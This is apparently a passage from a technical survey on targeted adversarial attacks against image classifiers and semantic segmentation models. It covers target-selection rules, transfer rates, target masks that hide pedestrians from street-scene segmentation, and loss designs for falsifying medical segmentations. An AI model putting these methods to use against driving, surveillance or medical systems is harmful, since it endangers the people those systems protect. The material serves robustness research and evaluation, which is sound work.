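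They also show that SSIM, a plausible measure of similarity, can rate similar images low and different images high. The horse and its slightly transformed copy have an SSIM of only 0.36. Two photographs of different animals score 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it score 0.77. Swapping the faces of two actors, Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, leaves SSIM at 0.95.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect replacement distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed two images with the same correct label closer together than two with different labels, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Any distance that researchers can actually write down will therefore misjudge some images.

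### Attacks with no norm limit

Some attackers drop the norm and instead make changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people. Three changed colours, and three used diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), usually without seeing the originals of the altered ones.

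Fazlija and colleagues also changed the test by requiring positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2 points. Finding no significant difference does not show that the images look the same, because the experiment may have had too few participants. All six attacks failed to meet the 0.2-point limit. The smallest gap was about 1.1 points, for a diffusion attack called AdvPP, which succeeded against the classifier on only 8 per cent of images. The largest was 2.7 points, for a recolouring attack called Natural Color Fool, which succeeded on 92 per cent.

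The attacks may have looked worse than usual because the classifier had been trained to resist L∞ perturbations of 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a more robust model may force an attacker to make more obvious changes.

Automatic quality measures did not reproduce the human ratings. Natural Color Fool had the best combined score on eight measures, although people found it the easiest to spot. Among 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, even the most consistent rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for three attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated the images on the same scale, gave negative ratings to 95 per cent of Natural Color Fool's images but only 29 per cent of AdvPP's.

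*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) studies a related question by having people rate how natural an image looks on a five-point scale. It does not attack a classifier, but it cites earlier findings that observers can miss substantial inconsistencies in lighting, shadows and reflections. An attacker who moved a shadow might therefore exceed every usual norm budget without anyone noticing.

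## Choosing the target and judging success

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the targeted fast gradient attack succeeded on 99 per cent, 51 per cent or 1 per cent of images against the same model, depending on how they chose the target. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless the researcher also states the rule for choosing t.

### Rules for choosing the target

Carlini and Wagner use three rules for choosing the target label t. In the average case, they pick t at random from the wrong labels. In the best case, they attack every wrong label and report the one that was easiest to reach, and in the worst case they report the hardest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view.

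Kurakin and colleagues target the least likely class, the one with the lowest probability on the unmodified image. This rule takes little computation because the attacker can read the target off the model's output before the attack. In the toy model, the least likely class is ostrich.

The least likely class is not always the hardest to reach. Suppose the toy model is linear, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 can reduce cat's lead over dog by at most 0.2 and its lead over ostrich by at most 0.4. The leads are 2 and 3, so reaching dog takes a norm of at least 10 and reaching ostrich takes at least 7.5, even though ostrich is the less likely class.

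The choice of rule makes a large difference to the distortion that Carlini and Wagner report for their own attacks, all of which succeeded every time:

| Data and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
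| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

According to the paper's text, the best and worst cases in the ImageNet rows come from 100 randomly chosen targets per image, but the table labels those columns "Untargeted" and "Least Likely". If the text is right, the true gap between best and worst cases is probably wider than the table shows, since a sample of 100 has only a one in ten chance of including the easiest of the 999 wrong classes.

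The rule for choosing the target can also change which attack looks better. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, Kurakin and colleagues' older iterative attack needed less distortion than Carlini and Wagner's in the best case (0.0078 against 0.0092), but more in the average case (0.014 against 0.013) and the worst case (0.023 against 0.019).

### The easiest target

Let d(t) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the model output t, and let d be the norm of the smallest one that makes it output any wrong label. Then

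d = the smallest d(t) over all t other than y

This holds because any perturbation that causes an error produces a specific wrong label. In the linear example, d is 7.5, the distance to ostrich. With a budget of 8, an exact attack (one that finds a successful perturbation within the budget whenever one exists) succeeds toward ostrich and fails toward dog, and an exact untargeted attack succeeds. So at any budget, the exact untargeted success rate is at least as high as the exact targeted rate under any rule for choosing the target.

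The two rates can differ greatly. If an attacker could push each image into only three of an ImageNet classifier's 999 wrong classes, attacks with random targets would succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time. The model would look almost perfectly robust, although an untargeted attack could make it fail on every image.

### One run per target

Real attacks are not exact, so an untargeted run can miss an error that a targeted run finds. Suppose the attacker can change the toy image only along one line, by an amount s between −1 and 1. Cat leads dog by 2 − s and ostrich by 3 + 4s. An untargeted attack with the margin loss reduces cat's lead over its strongest rival. At s = 0 that rival is dog, so the attack raises s until it reaches 1, where cat still leads dog by 1. An attack aimed at ostrich lowers s to −1, where ostrich leads cat by 1.

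Random restarts help only if at least one begins where ostrich is already the strongest rival. In this example, that is where s is below −0.2, and a random start falls there 40 per cent of the time.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to motivate an attack called MultiTargeted. Each restart picks a different wrong class t and raises z(t) − z(y), the target's logit minus the true label's. Although each restart has a target, any wrong label counts as a success, so the attack tests untargeted robustness.

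They prove that on a linear model, with a convex set of allowed perturbations such as an L2 or L∞ ball, running one targeted attack per wrong class always finds an error if there is one. Each logit difference is a linear function, so following its gradient leads to its highest point in the set. The untargeted attack instead maximizes the largest of these differences, which can have several peaks, so it may end at a lower one and miss the error.

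In an experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts found an error in 96.2 per cent of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.4 per cent of those where just one wrong class was reachable. The lower rate is a problem for testing defences, because a good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach.

That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but the same approach often works on them. The table below gives the models' accuracy under attack, so lower figures again mean a stronger attack. The first three rows are from Gowal and colleagues, who gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations. The remaining rows are from Croce and Hein, who compared five untargeted restarts with one targeted run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

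| Defended model and L∞ budget | Untargeted runs | One run per target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang, 8/255 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues, 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% |

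Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein's targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons. Some of that advantage may come from making nine runs instead of five. Gowal and colleagues used equal numbers of runs and still found an advantage on CIFAR-10, but only of about half a percentage point.

Both papers found the opposite result on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues found that Mądry's MNIST model is far from linear around each image, so the loss has many local peaks. They think extra restarts with a single loss are a better use of the computation.

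Running the attack separately for each target can also change a comparison between defences. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet models from the same research group, one of which had extra blocks to remove noise from its internal features. That model looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. The extra blocks had helped against random targets, which suggests that attacks could reach fewer wrong classes on that model. Ordinary PGD misses the most adversarial examples when few wrong classes are reachable.

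Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, two of which target nine wrong classes in turn. An image counts as a failure if any of the four changes its label. In 2020 they ran it on 49 defended models without random components. Accuracy was below the published figure for all but one model, and more than ten points below for 13. The best CIFAR-10 model in that test had 59.5 per cent accuracy under attack at 8/255, down from 89.7 per cent on unmodified images. An ImageNet model had 27.6 per cent at 4/255, down from 63.4.

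### Borderline successes

An attack can count as successful when the target's probability is only 0.3, as long as every other class has a lower one. For example, the probabilities might be 0.30 for ostrich (the target), 0.28 for cat, 0.22 for dog and 0.20 for truck. The ostrich logit is then only 0.07 above the cat logit, and rounding the pixel values might reverse their order. If a system ignores predictions below 0.5, this attack fails against it, so the success condition should include that threshold.

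A targeted attack usually counts as successful only if the target becomes the model's top prediction, so reaching the top five is not enough. ImageNet researchers often report top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five most probable. Applying the same standard to targeted attacks would make them much easier, because a target already ranked second would succeed with no perturbation, and the model could still output the original label, such as "cat". The looser criterion suits an application that shows its user five suggestions, but its results are not comparable with ordinary targeted success rates.

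Some targets are close in meaning to the true label, as when both are breeds of sled dog, an example from Kurakin and colleagues. An attack that reaches such a target succeeds by definition, but its success is poor evidence that the attacker could reach an unrelated label. Random or least-likely targets mostly avoid this problem, and a researcher who uses similar labels can report those results separately.

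The model may also give an image the target label before any attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80 per cent accurate, the best-case attack needs no change on the other 20 per cent of images. With ten classes and random targets, about 2 per cent of attacks would succeed without any change, if the errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels. For ImageNet, they used only images that the model already classified correctly.

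Images that a model misclassifies even without an attack also lower its accuracy under attack. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model classifies 87.1 per cent of unmodified images correctly and 44.0 per cent under AutoAttack. It therefore fails on 56 per cent of all images under attack, but the attack changed the answer on only 49 per cent of the images the model had classified correctly.

### Why a chosen label transfers badly

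A perturbation made on a source model may lower the true label's logit on a different model, the victim, without raising the target label's logit enough. The victim then misclassifies the input as a third class instead of the target.

An edit that often causes errors can still rarely produce the target label. In *LFAA*, Wang, Shi and Wang (2023) used a simple edit rather than an optimised attack, replacing the fine texture of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with that of a bull mastiff picture. Five classifiers then gave a wrong label for 21.4 to 41.5 per cent of the photographs, but "bull mastiff" for only 0.3 to 6.1 per cent. Some of the wrong labels may be ordinary errors, since Wang and colleagues do not mention leaving out photographs that the classifiers already got wrong.

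Researchers offer several explanations for poor targeted transfer. Weng and colleagues attribute it to the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy, while Wang and colleagues argue that most perturbations contain too little of the target's own shape and texture. Su and colleagues found evidence that the perturbation depends too heavily on details of the source model. They made targeted examples on a ResNet-50 with seven existing methods, each of which had a success rate of about 98 per cent on that model. When they deleted the 0.5 per cent of the model's parameters that mattered most to each example, the success rate fell to between 16 and 51 per cent. Deleting the least important 0.5 per cent made almost no difference.

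Deleting important parameters damages a network anyway, so some of the fall is expected. But the attack Su and colleagues designed to depend more evenly on the parameters kept a success rate of 64.5 per cent in the same test, and also transferred better. At each step, it switches off a random few per cent of the parameters in certain layers, so the perturbation cannot depend on any particular ones.

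### Transfer rates from one source model

Su and colleagues report the following rates for their 2025 attack, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a single source model. The comparison column gives the best earlier method they tested.

| Source model | Victim models | Average targeted success | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Six transformer-based models | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Six transformer-based models | 40.3% | 22.8% |
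| Inception-v3 | Nine convolutional networks | 64.7% | 50.1% |
| ViT (a transformer) | Ten convolutional networks | 51.2% | 40.1% |

Convolutional networks and transformers are the two main designs for image classifiers. The paper reports an average of 68.0 per cent for Inception-v3, but that includes the attack's success on Inception-v3 itself. The table excludes that result for both this attack and the earlier method.

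Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the victim. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the attack succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time on LeViT, a transformer, and 15.6 per cent on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The rates varied even more across defences. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the target label 88.2 per cent of the time, whereas DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it, reduced the rate to 4.0 per cent.

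### More source models

An attacker can also make one perturbation against many source models at once by minimising their average loss toward t. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tried this with 1 to 64 classifiers at a budget of 8/255. They used 100 images and five targets (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). Success on the victims approximately followed

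success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of source models, and α and C are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The measured rates typically differ from this line by about five or six points, and the line must eventually flatten, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent.

Adding models works only if the attack combines their gradients well. If the attack simply averages the gradients, they increasingly cancel out as models are added, and the search stops making progress. Liu and colleagues therefore used methods that search for directions shared by the models' gradients.

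When they repeated the experiment with untargeted attacks, they had to lower the budget to 2/255, because at higher budgets success quickly reached 100 per cent and they could not measure a trend. By contrast, in one comparison of targeted attacks on three victim models at 8/255, the better method succeeded only 58 to 79 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues also used 12 CLIP image encoders as source models and tested the attacks on systems that describe pictures in words, including several commercial ones from 2024. Such a system has no fixed list of classes, so they counted an attack as successful if GPT classified the description as mentioning the target. This condition is looser than "the model outputs t", since a description can mention both the target and the original object.

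The success rate depended heavily on the target. At 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 99 per cent of cases and a car in 52 per cent. "Car" was the hardest of the five targets for all nine systems, at both 8/255 and 16/255. Liu and colleagues suggest that some labels are harder because they are less well represented in the training data, but this seems an unlikely explanation for cars. The paper's abstract claims a success rate above 90 per cent on GPT-4o, but only three of the five targets reached that level, and the average over all five is 86 per cent.

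## What a target mask is and how one is made

The attacks described so far aim at one label for a whole photograph, but a semantic segmentation model labels every pixel. For example, it turns a photograph of a street into a map in which some pixels are labeled "road", others "building" and others "person". Engineers use such maps in automated driving, video surveillance and robotics, which require locating objects as well as identifying them. An attacker who wants a particular output must choose a label for every pixel, and the resulting map is the target mask.

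### One classification per pixel

A segmentation model chooses one class for each pixel, just as an image classifier chooses one for the whole picture. With K classes, a classifier has K possible outputs, while a segmentation model has Kᴺ for a picture of N pixels. For example, a picture of two by two pixels with the classes cat, dog and ostrich has 3⁴ = 81 possible label maps. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) used 19 classes and street photographs of 1,024 by 512 pixels, which gives 19 to the power 524,288 possible maps, a number with about 670,000 digits.

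Hardly any of the possible label maps could describe a street. Choosing each pixel's label at random gives a map that looks like coloured static. An attacker who targets a segmentation model therefore needs a method for making the target mask, whereas the target for a classifier can be any wrong label from the list.

It is also less obvious that a small perturbation can produce the target. The number of possible perturbations does not rule it out, since a budget of ten grey levels lets each of a pixel's three colour values take 21 levels, which gives 9,261 colours per pixel, and there are only 19 labels to choose from. But each label depends on a large surrounding part of the picture, called its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels overlap. Changing one pixel therefore affects many labels at once, so the attacker cannot adjust the labels one by one.

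### What has to stay the same

The target mask divides the picture into an altered region, the pixels where the mask differs from the model's original prediction, and a preserved region, the pixels where the two agree. If the attacker wants to hide a pedestrian, the altered region is the pedestrian and the preserved region is everything else.

A targeted attack on a classifier replaces its only label, so there is nothing to preserve. A mask attack that hides the pedestrian but also scrambles the road has failed, because much of the output differs from what the attacker specified. The scrambled road could also reveal the attack. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022) complain that attacks often damage the segmentation so badly that anyone looking at it can tell something is wrong. Assion and colleagues use the term "output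 imperceptibility" for the opposite property, where the map still shows a plausible traffic situation.

One overall score would hide such a failure. If the pedestrian covers 1 per cent of the picture, an attacker who changes nothing gets an output that still contains the pedestrian but matches the target mask at 99 per cent of the pixels. Researchers therefore usually report one rate for the altered region and another for the preserved region.

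The preserved region keeps the model's predictions, including any wrong ones. Metzen and colleagues point out that the attacker does not know the correct label map but can run the model to get its predictions. If the model labeled some pavement as road, the target mask also labels it as road.

### Static and dynamic targets

Metzen and colleagues describe two ways of making a target mask from the model's own predictions. One is a static target, which uses the same map for every picture. For example, an attacker could record the model's prediction for an empty shop and make the model output that map while burglars are inside. This only makes sense if the camera does not move.

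For a camera in a moving car, they propose a dynamic target, which the attacker computes separately for each picture. To hide all pedestrians, the attacker runs the model and marks every pixel that it labels "person". The other pixels keep their labels, and each marked pixel takes the label of the nearest unmarked one. For a single row of pixels, this gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
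| Prediction | Wall | Wall | Person | Person | Person | Person | Road | Road |
| Target mask | Wall | Wall | Wall | Wall | Road | Road | Road | Road |

The altered region is pixels 3 to 6. The boundary between wall and road now runs through the middle of where the person stood. The real boundary may be elsewhere, but the map looks reasonable.

### One perturbation for many pictures

Metzen and colleagues tested both kinds of target with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every picture, including pictures not used to make it. To find one, they ran 60 steps of PGD on the loss averaged over a set of training pictures.

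The pictures came from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 44 cities. The model was FCN-8s, one of the first deep networks for segmentation. Its average intersection over union (IoU) on unmodified pictures was 64.8 per cent. For each class, the IoU is the area the predicted and correct regions share, divided by the area they cover together.

For the static target they used all 2,975 training pictures, and for the dynamic target the 1,700 that contained pedestrians. They then added each perturbation to 500 new pictures, with these results:

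| Budget in grey levels | Static target: pixels that match it | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

They chose ten grey levels as their main budget and say that people notice this noise only on closer inspection.

Cityscapes has no footage from a fixed camera, so the static target was a hand-labelled map of an unrelated street. This is a harder test than the burglary example, where most of the scene stays the same. The perturbation resembled the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings and fences. Given the perturbation alone, the network produced an output that looked much like the target.

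The 60.9 per cent at two grey levels is hard to interpret because most street pictures have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so even unrelated label maps agree at many pixels. Metzen and colleagues do not report the match for unperturbed images, which would show how much of it came from the attack.

The dynamic results look less impressive when counted in pixels. If pedestrians cover 1 per cent of a picture, hiding 92 per cent of them relabels about 4,800 pixels. The attack also relabels 14 per cent of the other pixels, about 72,700, or 15 for every pedestrian pixel hidden. The paper's conclusion that the rest of the map stays "nearly unchanged" is therefore generous, and elsewhere Metzen and colleagues concede that a person looking closely would probably become suspicious. When they made a separate perturbation for each picture, they hid the pedestrians and preserved the rest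 of the map almost perfectly, so most of the damage seems to come from using one perturbation for every picture.

The perturbations also worked on CamVid, another set of street pictures. The static attack made 78 per cent of pixels match its target, and the dynamic attack hid 84.5 per cent of pedestrian pixels while preserving 79.6 per cent of the others. On a different network, the static perturbation caused errors without producing the chosen output, as also happens with classifiers. Adding it to pictures for PSPNet, a more accurate model, reduced the output's IoU with the correct maps from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent, but the output's IoU with the target mask was only 9.5 per cent.

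### Borrowed masks, drawn shapes and plausible edits

An attacker can take a target mask from almost any source. In their attack on the Segment Anything model, Zhang and colleagues used circles and squares at random positions as targets. They also took the outline of a cow from one photograph and made the model output a similar outline for a photograph of a dog. Such targets help test how much control an attacker has over the output, but a person who saw a square where the dog should be would notice the error.

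Assion and colleagues suggest changing the size or position of objects. For example, a pedestrian who looks smaller in the segmentation may seem further away. In their demonstration, they instead made a pedestrian larger in the target mask by giving neighboring pixels the "person" label.

Chen and colleagues tried to make targets that fit the scene. They removed people, inserted them, or did both in different places. For removal, they gave each pixel the label that the model had ranked second in its original prediction, because assigning labels from neighbouring pixels by clustering took too long. They report that this works well, with people near a wall relabelled as wall and people near a pavement as pavement. It probably also makes the attack easier, since the second-ranked label's logit is the closest to the top label's.

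A second network was trained to produce a new perturbation for each picture, with a budget of ten grey levels. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of pixels in the altered region whose labels the attack changed as planned, and the second is the share of other pixels that kept their labels.

| Edit | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove people | 75% / 91% | 67% / 97% | 68% / 96% |
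| Insert people | 91% / 93% | 69% / 92% | 79% / 89% |
| Move people | 68% / 89% | 67% / 91% | 56% / 85% |

All three datasets consist of street scenes. Inserting people was easier than removing them. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the attack did not have to account for the surroundings. They add that the other labels were harder to preserve when inserting people, although this was true on only two of the three datasets.

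These rates do not measure whether the results look plausible. Chen and colleagues took the outline of an inserted person from an outside source, and their method does not ensure that the person stands on the ground. Traces of the removed people remain in their examples. They did not ask anyone to tell attacked maps from ordinary ones, which would have directly tested their claim that the attacks are stealthy.

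### Changing one region to relabel another

Until this point, the attacker could change every pixel of the picture. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, specify separately where the picture may change and where the labels should change. The perturbation mask M is 1 at pixels that the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. The fooling mask F is 1 at pixels that should get a new label and 0 at those that should keep their original one. The altered picture is x + M·δ, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. An attack is indirect if M and F have no pixel in common:

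MⱼFⱼ = 0 for every pixel j

For example, the attacker may change only the road and buildings to make the cars disappear. The whole perturbation then lies in the region whose labels should stay the same, so the model must still label the perturbed road as road.

Nakka and Salzmann tried this on 150 Cityscapes pictures in which vehicles covered at least 8 per cent of the image. They changed only the pixels of static things, such as roads and buildings, and tried to give each pixel of a moving object, such as a car or person, the nearest background label. The table shows how often they succeeded, first when they could change any static pixel by up to 2.6 grey levels, and then when the pixels they changed also had to be a minimum distance from every moving object.

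| Network | IoU on unmodified pictures | Any static pixel | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 56% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 79% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 85% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 85% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 0.34 | 76% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

In most runs, the labels outside the moving objects stayed the same more than 98 per cent of the time. But the changes made by the attacks from a distance were easily perceptible. Their budget was about 128 grey levels, and the largest change in a picture averaged between 64 and 125 levels, depending on the network and the distance. The success rates in the first column, for attacks with a much smaller budget, are better evidence that faint changes to the background can hide a car.

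Nakka and Salzmann also searched for the most effective background patches to perturb. When they limited the perturbation to 5 per cent of the static area, the attack still succeeded on 44 per cent of the moving-object pixels with PSANet, but on only 1 per cent with FCN.

They conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because those networks use information from a wider area. The wider area explains their results better than accuracy does. U-Net, which they trained themselves and report only in an appendix, was by far the least accurate of the six networks but among the most vulnerable to distant perturbations. DANet was barely more accurate than FCN but much easier to attack. FCN lacks the wide context, and a distant perturbation cannot change a label that does not depend on distant pixels.

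### Is erasing an object a targeted attack?

Zhang and colleagues liken removing a mask to an untargeted attack, because the new mask only has to differ from the original. They liken only their later experiments, which use chosen shapes such as circles and cows, to targeted attacks. Assion and colleagues instead classify removing pedestrians as an attack with a dynamic target, and use "untargeted" only for attacks that aim to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind.

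For Segment Anything, the second view is more convincing. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues attack, the model outlines one object at a time, so each pixel is either object or background. As with a two-class classifier, moving a pixel away from "object" moves it toward "background". If every object pixel changes and no other pixel does, the result must be the empty mask. The attacker has therefore specified the complete output in advance. To produce it, Zhang and colleagues use a loss that pushes the pixels' scores down to a fixed negative value.

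Their measure of success is less strict than their loss. They compute the IoU between the masks before and after the attack and count a low value as success, so by this measure the attack is untargeted. If the mask moved from the dog to a person standing next to it, the IoU could fall to zero and the attack would count as fully successful, even though the model would still be outlining an object.

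With more than two classes, requiring that a pixel not be labeled "pedestrian" doesn't determine its new label. In Cityscapes, 18 other labels remain for each pixel, so there are about 3.6 trillion ways to relabel a pedestrian only ten pixels in size. The attacker can choose one of them, as with a dynamic target, or accept any of them while still requiring the labels in the rest of the image to stay the same. Nakka and Salzmann formulate both versions. The second is untargeted in the altered region and targeted in the preserved region, so it doesn't quite fit the usual division into targeted and untargeted attacks.

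The choice also affects the reported success rate. Metzen and colleagues optimised toward the nearest-neighbour labels but counted a pedestrian pixel as hidden if it received any other label, so their 92 per cent success rate does not show how often the model output the planned label. The two rates can differ widely. When Nakka and Salzmann attacked PSANet from 100 pixels away, 97 per cent of the moving-object pixels changed their label, but only 65 per cent changed to the label in the target mask.

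## Turning a target mask into a loss

Once the attacker has a target mask, the loss for a single label extends to it directly. Each pixel has its own cross-entropy toward the label that the mask assigns to it. The attacker adds up these losses:

minimise over δ: L₁(x + δ, t₁) + L₂(x + δ, t₂) + … + L_N(x + δ, t_N)

subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here tᵢ is the target label of pixel i, and Lᵢ is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction at that pixel and tᵢ. N is the number of pixels and n is the number of values in the image, so n = 3N for a colour image. *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (Vo, Xie and Patel, 2022) writes the problem in this form and solves it with PGD. Some papers divide the sum by N, which doesn't change a step that uses only the sign of the gradient. Some attacks on Segment Anything use squared error instead of cross-entropy.

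The mask has a target label for every pixel, but there is only one δ, with one budget, for the whole picture.

### Pixels that share one perturbation

The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients of the pixel losses, and these gradients can conflict. Suppose increasing one colour value lowers the loss of one pixel in the altered region at a rate of 0.5 and raises the loss of each of three preserved pixels at a rate of 0.2. The total loss then rises at a rate of 0.1, so PGD decreases the value, which moves the altered pixel away from its target label. Overlapping receptive fields make such conflicts likely. But researchers have mostly judged the attacks below by the labels they produce, so it is unclear how much of any improvement comes from resolving conflicts.

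The total can also fall while the pixels that matter keep their old labels. Take a picture of 1,000 pixels in which the attacker wants to relabel 20 and preserve 980. Each of the 20 has a loss of 4, which means that the model gives its target label a probability of about 0.018. Each of the 980 has a loss of 0.05, or a probability of about 0.951. The total is

20 × 4 + 980 × 0.05 = 80 + 49 = 129

Before the attack begins, the output mask already agrees with the target mask at 98 per cent of the pixels. If the attack then raises the probabilities in the preserved region from 0.951 to 0.99, the loss there falls from 49 to about 10. This reduces the total loss by 30 per cent, from 129 to about 90, but leaves the output mask unchanged.

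The preserved pixels contribute 38 per cent of the loss but can have an even larger influence on the gradient. The derivative of each pixel's loss with respect to its target logit is p(t) − 1, which is about −0.98 for an altered pixel and −0.05 for a preserved one. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to 19.6 in the altered region and 47.8 in the preserved region, so the preserved region supplies 71 per cent of the total. The gradient for a given colour value also depends on how that value affects each logit, and some of the pixels' contributions will cancel out.

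### Weighting the two regions

The simplest remedy is to average the loss over each region separately and give each average a weight:

loss = a × (mean loss in the altered region) + b × (mean loss in the preserved region)

With a = b = 1, the loss in the example is 4 + 0.05 = 4.05, and 99 per cent of it now comes from the altered region. This is the same as counting each altered pixel 49 times.

But with these weights, the attack can lower the loss even while damaging a large part of the preserved region. Suppose a perturbation reduces the loss of all 20 altered pixels from 4 to 0.5, so that each gets its target label, and raises the loss of half the preserved pixels from 0.05 to 3. A loss of 3 means a probability of 0.05, so those 490 pixels have almost certainly lost their labels. The weighted total falls by half, from 4.05 to 2.03. A larger b would penalize this damage more, but it would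 also slow the attack on the 20 pixels, and the best ratio of the weights probably differs from picture to picture.

### Leaving out pixels already won

An attack can instead ignore pixels that already have their target label. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For each picture, DAG randomly assigns every class a wrong class as its target, so the target for all dog pixels might be "train". At each step, it finds the pixels that the model still labels correctly and sums, over only those pixels, the gradients of the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit. It rescales the sum so that no value moves by more than half a grey level, adds it to the picture, and repeats. It stops when no pixel has its correct label or after 200 steps.

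Xie and colleagues tested DAG on 736 pictures from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They left background pixels out of the attack. DAG reduced the mean IoU of the FCN-VGG network from 65.49 to 4.09 per cent in an average of 54 steps. They set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but the average change was less than half a grey level per value. When they shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns, the mean IoU was 65.47 per cent, so the errors came from the perturbation's pattern, not just its size.

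Although DAG assigns a wrong label to every pixel, its stopping rule is untargeted. DAG drops a pixel from the loss as soon as the pixel loses its original label, even if it has not reached the assigned one. For example, if a cat pixel is assigned the label "ostrich" but becomes "dog" first, DAG drops it.

*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) gives a properly targeted loss. Each pixel contributes its largest non-target logit minus its target logit, or zero if that difference is negative. This is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with κ = 0, summed over the pixels, so a pixel contributes until it has its target label. In the example, the 980 preserved pixels contribute nothing at first, and the attack works only on the other 20. If the attack accidentally changes a preserved pixel's label, that pixel starts to contribute.

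The adaptive segmentation mask attack (ASMA) also selects pixels in this way. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, developed it for medical images, where the model separates one structure from the background. They first tried a static version, which raises the score of the target label at every pixel throughout the run. The adaptive version does this only at pixels that do not yet have their target label. As more pixels reach their target label and are excluded, the summed gradient shrinks, so the full attack also takes larger steps as the IoU with the target mask increases. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient does not need this correction, because its step size is constant.

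They attacked two U-Nets, one trained to outline the optic disc in pictures of the eye and one trained to outline skin lesions. For each of 1,000 adversarial examples, they took the target mask from another picture in the same dataset, so the target had a medically plausible shape.

| Version | Eye: pixel agreement | Eye: IoU | Eye: L2 | Skin: pixel agreement | Skin: IoU | Skin: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
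| Static | 94% | 47% | 4.60 | 88% | 43% | 11.76 |
| Adaptive | 99% | 94% | 2.82 | 98% | 89% | 4.11 |
| Adaptive with longer steps | 99% | 97% | 2.47 | 98% | 89% | 3.88 |

Leaving pixels out of the loss once the model gave them their target label doubled the IoU and made the perturbation smaller. On the eye images, pixel agreement rose by only five points, because most of each image is background in both masks.

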